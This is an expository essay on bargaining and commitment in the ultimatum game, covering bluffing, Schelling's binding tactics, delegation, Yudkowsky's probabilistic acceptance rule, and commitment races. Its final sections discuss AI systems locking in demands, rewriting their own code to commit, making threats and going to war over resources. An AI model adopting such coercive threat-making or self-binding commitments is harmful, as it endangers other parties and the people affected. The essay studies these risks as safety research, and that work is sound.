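Responders with high thresholds want proposers to know them, while those with low thresholds would rather hide theirs or pretend to be tougher. If proposers see a responder's display with probability q, someone who appears to demand $9 but would accept $4 earns $9 when the display is seen and $4 otherwise, an average of 4 + 5q dollars. This is more than a responder earns by honestly showing a threshold of either $9 or $4 whenever q is between zero and one, so bluffing spreads. A proposer who sees a demand for $9 can meet it and keep $1, or offer $4 and keep $6 if the demand is a bluff and nothing if it is sincere. Once more than one in six such demands is a bluff, offering $4 earns the proposer more on average, and sincere responders lose their advantage too.

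How easily people can bluff depends on how proposers learn about thresholds. A record of accepted deals is difficult to fake, because anyone who takes a low offer risks others hearing of it. However, a newcomer with no record looks the same as someone who has never given in. Faces and manner are easier to control, but Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a 2018 experiment in which people used such cues to predict refusals with some success.

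A responder gains nothing from even a sincere threshold if the proposer won't offer that much. Most informed proposers in Poulsen and Tan's experiment matched no threshold above $5. If all informed proposers behave this way, a responder who demands more than the going rate of $4 can earn at most 5q on average, so demanding more is worthwhile only when q exceeds 80%.

Stubborn proposers face the same difficulty as stubborn responders. Refusing to pay $9 costs them $1 and helps them only if responders can tell in advance that they will refuse. But selection against this stubbornness is weak because they lose only $1. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that if responders could see and adapt to the proposer's limit, the advantage would return to proposers. They expect that proposers' greater ability to commit will keep thresholds from rising above half, but they do not model this effect.

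Players in the simulations also cannot choose whom they meet. If they could, proposers would avoid responders known to demand $9. This would resemble the experiment that CORE Econ describes, in which competition between responders lowered accepted offers. Partner choice can also help responders if they can avoid stingy proposers, and *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) lists it among the ways in which reputation promotes fairness.

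High thresholds also prevent deals when proposers can't see them. Suppose again that half of responders demand $9, and that proposers see thresholds half the time. A quarter of all encounters then end in refusal. Responders average $4.25, 25 cents more than in a population where everyone takes $4, while proposers' average falls from $6 to $3.25. Uninformed proposers could avoid refusals by offering everyone $9, but they would keep only $1 per deal. They earn more this way only when more than five-sixths of responders demand $9. Until then, both sides get nothing whenever an uninformed proposer meets one of these responders.

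## Responders who bind themselves before the offer

In the evolutionary models, players inherit their thresholds. A responder can also set one deliberately by making a commitment before the offer arrives. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic account of this tactic. A bargainer who is free to concede will face pressure to do so, so visibly losing that freedom can strengthen their position. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

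### A house buyer's bet

In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. Suppose the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, would accept as little as $15,000, and names a single price. The seller asks for $20,000 and takes the whole $5,000 surplus. Announcing a limit of $16,000 doesn't help the buyer, because the seller knows the buyer would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000.

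Now suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that they will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $19,000 would then leave the buyer $4,000 worse off than walking away, while paying $16,000 would leave them $4,000 better off. A seller who sees the bet charges $16,000, so the buyer doesn't lose the $5,000.

With a forfeit of only $1,000, the buyer would pay almost $19,000, and the seller would charge that. The forfeit must be at least $4,000 to hold the price at $16,000. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum and a penalty for backing down from it. A responder who demands $7 of a $10 pie but would lose only $3 by backing down gains from accepting anything above $3, so the real threshold is about $3. Such partial commitments are common, but proposers in the experiment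 conceded more to credible ones.

As with any threshold, the bet works only if the seller learns of it before naming a price and hasn't already made a binding promise to take no less than, say, $19,000.

The bet is hard to make irreversible because, as Schelling points out, the seller could pay the third party to cancel it. The third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so even $100 would be worth taking, and the seller could then charge $20,000 again. The buyer could guard against this by betting with many people, or with someone who is hard to reach. Schelling also imagined firms that would hold such contracts as a business and refuse every request to renegotiate, because their reputation would be worth more than any single payment.

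Most real commitments are less binding than a bet. Negotiators may announce a position in public so that retreating would embarrass them, or point to other negotiations in which a concession would count against them. Schelling thought that such pledges work better when they rest on a principle. A negotiator who claims to be immovable at $2.07½ is hard to believe unless the figure follows from a rule, such as matching the cost of living. Equal division is such a rule, which may be another reason most responders in Jena set their visible minimums at half of the pie. The other side can still argue that the rule is ambiguous and allows a lower figure.

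### Hiring an agent

A responder can also commit by handing the decision to an agent. The agent may have instructions that nobody can change in time, like a messenger who is already too far away to call back, or may have incentives that differ from the responder's. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver, because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents.

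Suppose a responder in the $10 game promises an agent 50 cents for any deal worth at least $7, and the agent must pay $1 for accepting anything less. If the offer is $6, the agent does better by refusing. A proposer who has read the contract therefore offers $7 and keeps $3, and the responder ends up with $6.50. But if the proposer offered $6 anyway, the responder and the agent would both want to cancel the contract, since they could share $6 instead of getting nothing. A proposer who expects them to do this will offer very little, so the contract helps the responder only if the responder and the agent can't renegotiate it.

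Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which players hire agents under contracts that everyone knows. They showed that every Pareto-optimal outcome, one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. Any division of $10 that leaves no money unclaimed is Pareto optimal. Visible contracts could therefore make $7 for the responder the unique equilibrium, compared with a cent or nothing in the plain game. They could also do this for $3, so the result doesn't favor responders in particular.

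If the proposer can't see the contract, the offer can't depend on it. If the proposer expects a soft agent and offers one cent, a responder who has secretly hired a tough agent gets nothing instead of a cent. If the proposer expects a tough agent and offers $5, the responder gets $5 with either kind of agent. Secretly hiring a tough agent therefore never raises the responder's payoff. It does make the threat of refusal credible, because an agent under a tough contract would turn down $3. But the offer still depends on what the proposer expects, and both $5 and one cent were already Nash equilibrium outcomes without agents.

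Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, gives conditions under which a hidden contract between an employer and an agent has no value as a commitment, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes. The conditions are that everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting the agent to serve the employer's interests, and that the agent and employer have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz shows that a hidden contract can work as a commitment when these conditions fail. This is presumably because the other side can then expect the agent to behave differently from the employer, even without seeing the contract.

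Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegation in a simple ultimatum game. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, delegates whose incentives the other side could observe benefited the side that sent them, whether proposer or responder. Fershtman and Gneezy found, however, that unobserved delegation reduced the responder's share because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept tough offers.

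A modest change in what proposers expect can greatly change the offer. The best offer to the American students in the earlier table was $3. If a proposer expected delegates to refuse each offer only three-quarters as often as those students did, the best offer would be $1, which would earn the proposer $6.30 on average, compared with $6.21 for an offer of $3.

Proposers who used a delegate also got a larger share, whether the delegate was required or optional. They did not use the delegate as a commitment device, so Fershtman and Gneezy conclude that delegation must have some other effect as well. Perhaps responders are less inclined to punish greed when the offer comes from a third person. Responders' gains from visible delegates may therefore not have come entirely from commitment.

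### Several responders and one deal

A responder who holds out for more can lose the deal to another who will take less. The experiment with competing responders that CORE Econ describes comes from *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition* (Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr, 2008), which also reports versions with five responders and with two proposers. In Zurich, 238 students played 20 rounds, and a computer randomly rematched them each time. When there were several responders, the proposer made one offer to all of them, and they answered simultaneously. If more than one accepted, a random draw decided which of them got the offered share. The table scales the results to a $10 pie.

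| Version | Prediction for selfish players | Average accepted offer, all rounds | Average accepted offer, final round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One proposer, one responder | $0.10 or less | $4.27 | $4.11 |
| One proposer, two responders | $0.10 or less | $2.55 | $1.88 |
| One proposer, five responders | $0.10 or less | $1.62 | $1.38 |
| Two proposers, one responder | $9.80 or more | $7.03 | $7.78 |

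In theory, competition can't hurt selfish responders, because they get almost nothing even without it. In the final round of the experiment, adding a single competing responder cut the accepted offer by more than half.

Part of the reason is probability. If half of all responders refuse anything under $3 and the other half accept any offer, a lone responder refuses $1 half the time, but five responders all refuse it only once in 32 times. Individual responders also became more willing to accept low offers. All of them refused offers below $1 when they were alone, but only 50–78% did when they had competitors.

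Fischbacher and colleagues explain this softening with Fehr and Schmidt's model, which averages the payoff gaps between a player and each of the others. A responder with α = 2 would refuse anything under $4 when alone, but the calculation changes if the offer is $1 and one competitor is sure to accept it. A responder who refuses gets nothing and is $9 behind the proposer and $1 behind the competitor. The average gap is $5, so the utility is −10. Accepting and losing the draw also gives −10. Accepting and winning gives $1 and leaves the responder $8 behind only the proposer, so the average gap is $4 and the utility is 1 − 8 = −7, or slightly lower if the responder also dislikes being ahead. Accepting is now better because refusal can no longer prevent an unequal outcome.

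The responders also said whether they expected their competitors to accept. Fischbacher and colleagues found that these expectations were the main reason behavior changed between versions. This is further evidence against explaining refusals as mistakes by selfish people. A responder loses less money by refusing when a competitor will probably accept anyway, so competition should make mistaken refusals more common, but responders refused less often.

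The model's numerical predictions are also close. It predicts average accepted offers of $4.34 with one responder and $1.70 with two, using values of α that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen to fit earlier experiments. The second prediction is weaker evidence for the model, because the model has several equilibria when responders compete, and Fischbacher and colleagues report the one with the highest offers.

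Competition between proposers has the opposite effect. *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared two-person bargaining with markets in which nine proposers competed for one responder, who had to take the highest offer. The markets converged to equilibrium in all four countries, so the responder got nearly everything. The two-person bargains differed from the theoretical prediction in every country.

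### Binding all the responders together

The responders in Zurich could not commit themselves in advance, but if just one of them had, it would have helped that responder little. Suppose one responder is visibly committed to refusing anything under $7 and another accepts anything. The proposer offers a cent, the second responder takes it, and the first gets nothing.

If both responders commit to $7, each has an even chance of getting it, worth $3.50 on average. But either could be sure of the deal by committing to $6.99, since the proposer would rather pay a cent less. The other then has a reason to commit to $6.98, and so on until they demand only a cent or two. Rival AI developers would be similarly tempted to undercut each other if they bargained separately with one AI system.

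To hold out for $7 together, the responders need a commitment that covers everyone who could take the deal and penalizes anyone who breaks it. If all the others refuse an offer of $6.99, a responder who accepts it gains $6.99, so the penalty must be at least that much. By contrast, each of five responders can expect only $1.40 on average from holding out successfully, unless they agree to share the money.

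No responder wants to sign such an agreement alone, because a lone signer drops out of the competition. The responders could agree that the commitment takes effect only once everybody has signed, but the last to sign could then demand something extra.

An agreement among responders to refuse low offers might need less enforcement if many of them dislike unequal outcomes. In the model that Fischbacher and colleagues use, the responder who minds inequality least determines the highest offer that responders can hold out for. The others accept low offers because they expect that responder to accept them. A penalty that reliably stopped those who mind inequality least from accepting low offers could therefore lead the rest to refuse without facing a penalty.

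A labor union comes close to this kind of joint commitment. Schelling describes union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect management to counter with $1.60. They persuade their members that management can afford $2 and that negotiators who get much less are incompetent. The officials then can't settle for $1.60 without risking their positions, even if they want to. When several unions pool their strike funds, each visibly has less reason to avoid a strike, which makes the threat more convincing. The tactic fails if management can't pay $2, and it is much weaker if management can hire nonunion workers at $1.60.

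## Accepting unfair offers only some of the time

A fixed threshold can turn a small disagreement about fairness into a failed deal. Suppose a responder commits to refusing anything under $5, and the proposer sincerely believes $4.90 is fair and won't go higher. Both get nothing over a difference of 10 cents. A responder who would accept $4.90 avoids this, but a proposer who can predict that will offer $4.90 regardless of what it thinks is fair, and the same reasoning applies to $4.80.

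In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a compromise in which an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side ends up with less than it would have received from a fair one. In a later version, the responder accepts an unfair offer with some probability and otherwise refuses it.

### How often to accept

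Let F be the share that the responder considers fair for the proposer, D the larger share that the proposer demands, and p the probability that the responder accepts. The proposer receives D with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pD. The proposer gains nothing by demanding D instead of F if pD is less than F, so the responder accepts with a probability just under F/D.

If a fair share of a $10 pie is $5 and the proposer demands $8, the responder accepts slightly less than 62.5% of the time. The proposer then gets just under $5 on average, and the responder gets just under $1.25.

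In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests accepting with probability (F/D)^1.01, which is always slightly below F/D. The table gives the results for the $10 game.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

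The proposer's average earnings fall by less than a cent for each extra dollar demanded, and even this small drop makes $5 the best offer for a proposer who knows the policy and cares only about money. The responder would certainly accept more than $5, but the proposer would keep less than by offering $5.

The predictor may know the policy, but it must not be able to predict the random outcome. Suppose the responder draws a random number between 0 and 1 before the offer and accepts any demand for which F/D is above that number. A predictor who can foresee the number demands the most that the responder will accept. Half the time the number is below 0.5, and the predictor can take the whole $10. Averaged over all draws, it gets about $8.47. The responder should therefore draw the number only after the offer is final, from a source that the predictor can't model. This could be difficult for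 a computer program that the other side can copy and run.

Laboratory responders refuse low offers much more often than the rule requires. In the acceptance rates that Yudkowsky cites, people accepted $4 offers 79% of the time and $3 offers only 45% of the time, so offering $3 earned proposers an average of $3.15. Yudkowsky suggests that refusing this often may make sense when some responders are soft, meaning they accept low offers too readily. If most people accept $3 70% of the time, the offer earns $4.90 from them, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. But if soft responders accept it 90% of the time, it earns $6.30 from them, and a proposer who can't tell the two groups apart should offer everyone $3 once more than one responder in 14 is soft. The others can prevent this by refusing $3 more often. They have no reason to do so if the proposer can predict which responders are soft.

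If each person had a different fixed threshold, the population would have the same average acceptance rates, so these averages don't show that anybody refuses at random.

### When the two sides honestly disagree

Yudkowsky's original example involves two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a program that defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Cooperating throughout gives them (12, 12), and defecting throughout (8, 8). The second program might offer to cooperate in only three rounds if the first cooperates in all four, which would give (9, 14). The first would get one point more by accepting than if both defected throughout. But if others could see that it accepts such bargains, they would never offer it anything better, so Yudkowsky argues that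 it should refuse.

Suppose the second program honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. If each program insists on its own fair split, they end up at (8, 8). Yudkowsky's 2013 post recommends that the first program refuse (11, 13) but accept something like (10, 11). The second program then gets 11, which is more than 8 but less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to equal shares, so it has no reason to exaggerate what it thinks it deserves. To find such a bargain, each side could list outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair and getting worse for both sides at every step, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). They could then settle where the lists meet.

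A commenter on the post suggested accepting unfair offers at random instead. If the first program accepts (11, 13) 80% of the time and both defect throughout the rest of the time, the second gets 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 on average, and the first gets 10.4. The 80% comes from the same derivation as before, adjusted for the payoff d that the second program gets without a deal. The acceptance probability p must be less than (F − d)/(D − d), which here is (12 − 8)/(13 − 8) = 0.8. At exactly 80%, the second program neither gains nor loses by holding out for 13, so the first should accept slightly less often.

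Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. The second program's standard of fairness gives the first program 11, and the first program's standard gives the second 12, so the result is (11, 12). Neither side can raise its own payoff by claiming more, because its standard affects only what the other side gets.

| How the first program responds | First program | Second program |
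| --- | --- | --- |
| Insists on (12, 12), so no deal | 8 | 8 |
| Accepts a bargain that is worse for both | 10 | 11 |
| Accepts (11, 13) 80% of the time | 10.4 | 12 |
| Uses Armstrong's method | 11 | 12 |
| Accepts (11, 13) every time | 11 | 13 |

Armstrong's method gives the first program more than random acceptance does, without leaving the second worse off. However, it gives neither side a reason to be generous. A program that is indifferent between two outcomes might choose the one that hurts its partner, and one commenter called such players "pirates". Under Armstrong's method, a pirate can claim that its partner deserves only 8 and lose nothing by it. It could also threaten to do so unless its partner makes a concession. Yudkowsky's approach deters pirates because they lose at least a little with every step away from the fair outcome. If both sides follow his approach, their result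 approaches Armstrong's as that penalty shrinks toward zero.

In the $10 game, a proposer who thinks $6 is a fair share would get $5 under Armstrong's method, and a responder who thinks an equal split is fair would get $4. Nobody gets the remaining dollar. Another suggestion was to give it to a third person so that no money is wasted. But the proposer could secretly arrange to share the dollar with that person, and would then profit from the unfair claim.

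Armstrong had earlier proved that every bargaining method creates some waste or gives the players a reason to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky responded by suggesting random acceptance to keep the waste small. If the fair share is F and the proposer demands D, the chance of losing the deal is about 1 − F/D. With a fair share of $5, that chance is 2% for a demand of $5.10 and 37.5% for a demand of $8.

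### Responders who ask for too much

The same rule protects a proposer from a responder with a high threshold. If a responder insists on $6 and the proposer thinks $5 is fair, the proposer can offer $6 with probability just under 5/6 and otherwise offer less, which the responder will refuse. On average, the responder then gets slightly less than $5 and the proposer gets about $3.33, so the responder would have done better to ask for $5.

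Accepting unfair offers only some of the time weakens the commitments that responders used in earlier examples. Schelling's house buyer used a bet to secure $4,000 of the $5,000 surplus. A seller who considers $2,500 each to be fair can instead agree to the buyer's price of $16,000 with a probability just under 2,500/4,000, or 62.5%. The buyer's average gain is then slightly less than the $2,500 available without a bet. Committing earlier doesn't help against such a seller, but two parties may still race to commit.

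Under Yudkowsky's rule, the proposers in Poulsen and Tan's experiment who refused to pay more than half would have met a demand for $7 about 71% of the time, earning $2.14 on average instead of nothing. Responders would still have gained nothing by asking for more than $5.

The rule should apply only to thresholds that someone adopted to get a better deal. If a responder demands $6 because another buyer is offering $6, then $6 is the responder's reservation point. The surplus is only $4, and an equal split of it would give the responder $8. A proposer who treats the demand as a tactic risks losing a good deal. Yudkowsky similarly points out that rejecting a harvest that seems unfairly small will not make the field yield more.

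Responders who know that a proposer makes this exception will try to disguise their tactics as facts about the environment. For example, a program could rewrite itself into something very simple that accepts only $9. Yudkowsky therefore recommends offering $9 to such a program with at most 55% probability, at least if the proposer believes that somebody designed it to behave this way. The proposer needs to know where the threshold came from as well as what it is.

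### Formal versions

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) extends the 2013 idea to any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in everyone's fair set.

The method needs the players' fair sets to overlap, meaning that at least one outcome is fair to everybody. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, guarantees this under three conditions. Whatever the others do, each player must have at least one response they consider fair, any mixture of two fair responses must also be fair, and the fair responses must not change abruptly when the others' behavior changes slightly. The set of outcomes that everybody considers fair is also closed and bounded, so it contains one that is best for the first player. If there are several,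 the players choose the one that is best for the second player, and so on, which yields a Pareto-optimal outcome.

Mutual bias can leave both players worse off. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma would get 1 each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected, but each thinks that they deserve 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1 only if the other gets less than 0.8, with the other's payoff falling by 0.1 for every unit of their own shortfall. Both then get x, where x = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − x), or about 0.77. They both lose nearly a quarter of what they could have had because each wants 10% more than an equal share.

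The method doesn't specify which outcomes are fair, and a player's fair set may include outcomes in which they exploit someone else. The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", is one proposed standard of fairness. In a two-player game with side payments, a hypothetical coin toss determines who has the initiative. That player takes as much of the surplus as possible while leaving the other just willing to cooperate, and the ROSE value is the average of the two possible results. When two players divide $10 and have no alternatives, whoever has the initiative gets everything, so the ROSE value is $5 each.

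The ROSE value also resists some threats. Suppose the responder has a button that destroys $4 of the proposer's money at no cost to the responder. If they measured their gains from the threatened outcome, in which the proposer has lost $4 and the responder has nothing, they would have $14 to share. An equal split would leave the responder with $7 and the proposer with $3. The ROSE value stays at $5 each because pressing the button would reduce both the amount the proposer needs to cooperate and their combined total by $4.

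Threats that depend on the other side's choice can still work. Under the ROSE value, a player who can make every option except surrender worse for the other side gains something. The gain depends on how much the threatened player can give up rather than on how much harm the threat would do. Games without side payments may also have several ROSE outcomes, and the players would have to bargain over which one to choose.

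### Limits of the rule

The derivation works for any value of F, so a greedy responder could decide that the proposer's fair share is $1 and accept a demand of D dollars with a probability just under 1/D. A proposer who knows this and cares only about money will offer $9. If the proposer is equally greedy and demands $9, the responder accepts only about one time in nine, so the proposer averages about $1 and the responder about 11 cents. The rule therefore keeps waste small only if the two sides' ideas of fairness are close.

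Equal shares are an obvious choice when strangers divide $10, but they are harder to define when one side worked more for the money or when the payoffs are not in money. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by 10 doesn't change that player's choices, so there is no natural sense in which (12, 12) is equal and (120, 12) is not. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome, and according to the 2016 version, nobody has derived the rule from more basic principles.

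Refusal also costs the proposer less if somebody else might take the deal, as Yudkowsky noted in 2013. Suppose a proposer who demands $8 and is refused can still get $5 from another responder. If the first responder accepts 62.5% of the time, the demand earns the proposer $6.88 on average. In the adjusted formula, d is now $5, so (F − d)/(D − d) is zero and the first responder would have to refuse every time. Even then, the proposer would lose nothing by trying. With five responders who each follow the original rule, a proposer who demands $8 from each in turn until one accepts will average $7.94.

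The proposer must also believe that the responder will carry out the refusal. Even when the draw requires a refusal, a responder offered $2 would rather have the money. One solution is a binding commitment to follow the draw. Yudkowsky argues instead for what he calls logical decision theory, in which an agent considers how its way of deciding affects anyone who predicts it. Such an agent refuses because the proposer's offer depended on a prediction of whether it would refuse. This helps only if the proposer can predict the agent, and few people can predict one another.

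*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how an employee who ran a risk analytics team tried this at work. Before a performance review, the employee told their boss how likely they were to stay at the company depending on the result. The probability was 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average rating, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if they were put on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll. The employee had offered to fix the random number in advance in a way the boss could check later, but the company did not think it necessary. One commenter warned that in a workplace less used to quantitative risk, the same announcement could permanently damage trust.

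Other readers questioned whether random acceptance improves on a fixed threshold. A responder who announces that they will refuse anything under $5 gives a well-informed proposer the same reason to offer $5, and leaves less room for wishful thinking. Under Yudkowsky's formula, a demand for $8 earns almost as much on average as a fair offer, so a proposer who overestimates the chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points expects about $5.38 and makes the demand. The responder could allow for such errors by refusing more often, but would then lose more deals in honest disagreements about what is fair.

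More elaborate acceptance rules can leave the responder worse off. One reader asked why a responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered, to give the proposer a reason to offer more than half. The proposer's best offer would then be two-thirds of the pie, but the responder would accept it only four times in nine and earn $2.96 on average, compared with $5 under a simpler policy.

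Finally, some proposers don't respond to incentives. They may have fixed their offer before learning whom they would face, as a store does when it charges every customer the same price. Against a proposer who will demand $8 no matter what, a responder who accepts everything gets $2, one who follows the rule averages $1.25, and one with a fixed threshold of $5 gets nothing. In a mix of such proposers and money-minded predictors, following the rule earns more on average than accepting everything once predictors make up more than about 13%.

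## Two sides that both hurry to commit

A commitment to refuse low offers helps a responder only if the proposer learns of it before making a binding commitment of their own. When both sides can bind themselves, each has a reason to do it first. In the resulting commitment race, they may lock in demands that add up to more than there is to divide.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can create a successor that will demand 60% of it no matter what. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60% before either learns of the other's demand.

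### How often the two sides collide

Suppose two sides divide 100. If neither commits, they get 50 each. If only one commits to taking 60, it gets 60 and the other accepts the remaining 40. If both commit to 60, the deal fails and they get nothing. Neither can see the other's choice before making its own.

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In one kind of equilibrium, one side commits and the other waits, but nothing determines which side does which. In another, symmetric equilibrium, each side commits with probability p. Committing earns 60(1 − p) on average, and waiting earns 50(1 − p) + 40p. These are equal when p = 0.2, so each side expects 48, and both commit 4% of the time.

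For any demand x between 50 and 100, the same calculation gives p = (x − 50)/50 and an average payoff of x(100 − x)/50.

| Demand | Chance that each side commits | Chance of a collision | Each side's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |
| 99 | 98% | 96% | 2 |

Both sides would do better if neither could commit. Small demands waste little, but sides that can choose how much to demand will ask for more. Against an opponent who commits to 60 one time in five and otherwise accepts whatever is left, committing to 60 earns 48 on average, while committing to 90 earns 72, because both demands fail only when the opponent also commits.

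Economists formalized this danger decades before anyone applied it to AI. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models two sides that each commit to a demand without knowing how costly it will be to back down. Each may demand a lot, hoping that its own cost will turn out high and the other side's low. If both costs turn out high, neither side backs down and the bargain fails.

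In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied commitments that cost a little to make. If attempts to commit never fail and the players rule out every strategy that is sure to do worse than another, three outcomes remain: one side gets everything, the other side gets everything, or there is a high probability of conflict. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 and committing to take everything costs 1. In the third outcome, each side commits 98% of the time and expects a payoff of only 1.

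If attempts to commit succeed only with some probability q below 1, the only remaining outcome is that both sides always try, and the deal fails with probability q² because both succeed. Suppose q is 0.9 and the sides split the 100 equally when both attempts fail. Before subtracting the small cost of trying, a side raises its average from 50 to 95 by trying if the other side doesn't. If the other side does try, trying raises the average from 5 to 9.5, because the other attempt might fail. Both sides therefore try, the deal fails 81% of the time, and each side averages 9.5 instead of the 50 it would get if neither tried.

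In Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model, however, both sides know the penalty for backing down, the penalty rises with the size of the concession, and they reach an agreement without waste. The serious danger comes from commitments that nobody can revoke, or whose strength the two sides don't know when they make them.

### Kokotajlo's argument about AI

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems might fall into such races. The argument concerns "consequentialists" in the unusually narrow sense of agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore history, including whether somebody created their present options through malicious behavior. A responder that cares only about money fits this definition because it accepts $1 out of $10 regardless of how the proposer came to offer so little.

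Kokotajlo describes such agents as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would be worse than the threatened harm. Whichever commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

Which agent is "first" depends on how much each knows about the other when it decides, not on clock time. A program written today is effectively second if it can predict a program that somebody will write next year and adapts to the prediction.

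Consequentialists would gain as a group by learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing earlier. An AI might therefore bind itself while it still understands bargaining poorly. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs resolve to punish bullying. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so they go to war when they meet years later.

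These two standards of fairness can produce very different divisions. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, so each AI gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could gain, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each AI insists on the standard that favors it, their demands add up to about 117 units.

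People seldom fight this way, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect worse from AIs. An AI may be able to bind itself by changing its own code, and to prove that it has done so. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, or may care less about their reputations. Kokotajlo was not certain in 2019 that the problem was big, but by September 2020 ranked it among the most important things to think about. One reader objected that a threat can extract no more than the harm it would cause if carried out, so commitment tactics would matter mainly between parties of similar strength.

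### Why a predictor may choose not to look

A predictor is especially vulnerable in a commitment race. Suppose a simple program refuses anything under 90 out of 100 and cannot model the other side. A predictor that examines the program and then picks the best reply will accept 10. The predictor adapts its policy to the program's fixed demand, so the party with less computing power gets the larger share.

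The predictor could avoid this by not looking, which another reader of Kokotajlo's post compared to wearing a blindfold in Chicken. A driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. The experiment by Poulsen and Roos supports the idea, since players who publicly refused to see the other side's demand earned more than those who looked.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a case in which an AI wants to follow a sophisticated bargaining policy but can't yet make it credible. Until it can, the AI could block itself from learning about the other side's commitments, so that the other side gains nothing by committing early. This is risky because the other side may be doing the same.

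Refusing to look also doesn't help the predictor against someone who has already committed. Suppose everybody would commit to demanding 90 against a predictor that looks, leaving it with 10. If the predictor publicly refuses to look and insists on 50, it gets nothing from those who commit to 90 anyway and 50 from the rest. Refusing to look is better if fewer than 80% commit anyway.

Kokotajlo replied that refusing to observe the other side is a kind of commitment, because it binds a party to act on its guesses. Two parties could therefore both rush to stop observing each other, and end up in conflict because each wrongly guessed that the other would keep watching.

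### Whether sensible agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. Committing early gains nothing against an agent who follows his rule of accepting unfair demands only some of the time. He also doubts any theory in which the agent with less computing power gets $9 out of $10.

Kokotajlo largely agreed, but pointed out that such an agent is not a consequentialist in the narrow sense. The worry is that people might build AIs that are narrow consequentialists. Experts usually describe rationality as making the best reply to what others do, which a committed opponent can exploit. An AI might also pick up this way of thinking early in its development and be caught in a race to commit before it learns a better one.

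The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in 1984. Two people share an island. One of them always carries out threats, and forces the other to work by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. The victim can escape by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, since making a threat would then bring the bomber only harm. But if the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the victim hands over a coconut, both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but not to ignore the threat over the coconut.

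Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubts that Yudkowsky's answer is a general solution. It covers only one game, and nobody has turned the reasoning into a decision theory that covers other cases. Dai finds it just as plausible that everyone will try to win the races as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky accepted that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

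DiGiovanni objected that aggressors can reason just as defenders do. A defender refuses to compromise with high demands because compromising would invite more of them, and an aggressor can refuse to compromise with the defender's idea of fairness because giving way would reduce its bargaining power. The defender's policy deters only opponents who adjust to it, and an opponent who expects others to adjust has a reason to hold firm.

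Another commenter extended this to standards of fairness. The commenter suggested that an opponent could punish Yudkowsky's policy more the further his idea of a fair share was from its own, which would give him a reason to change his mind. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse such an opponent's offers no matter how sophisticated its reasoning, so it would gain nothing. The commenter pointed out that the refusals would hurt him too, and asked why most superintelligences should share the intuition behind them. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that AIs will follow his rule or have similar ideas of what is fair.

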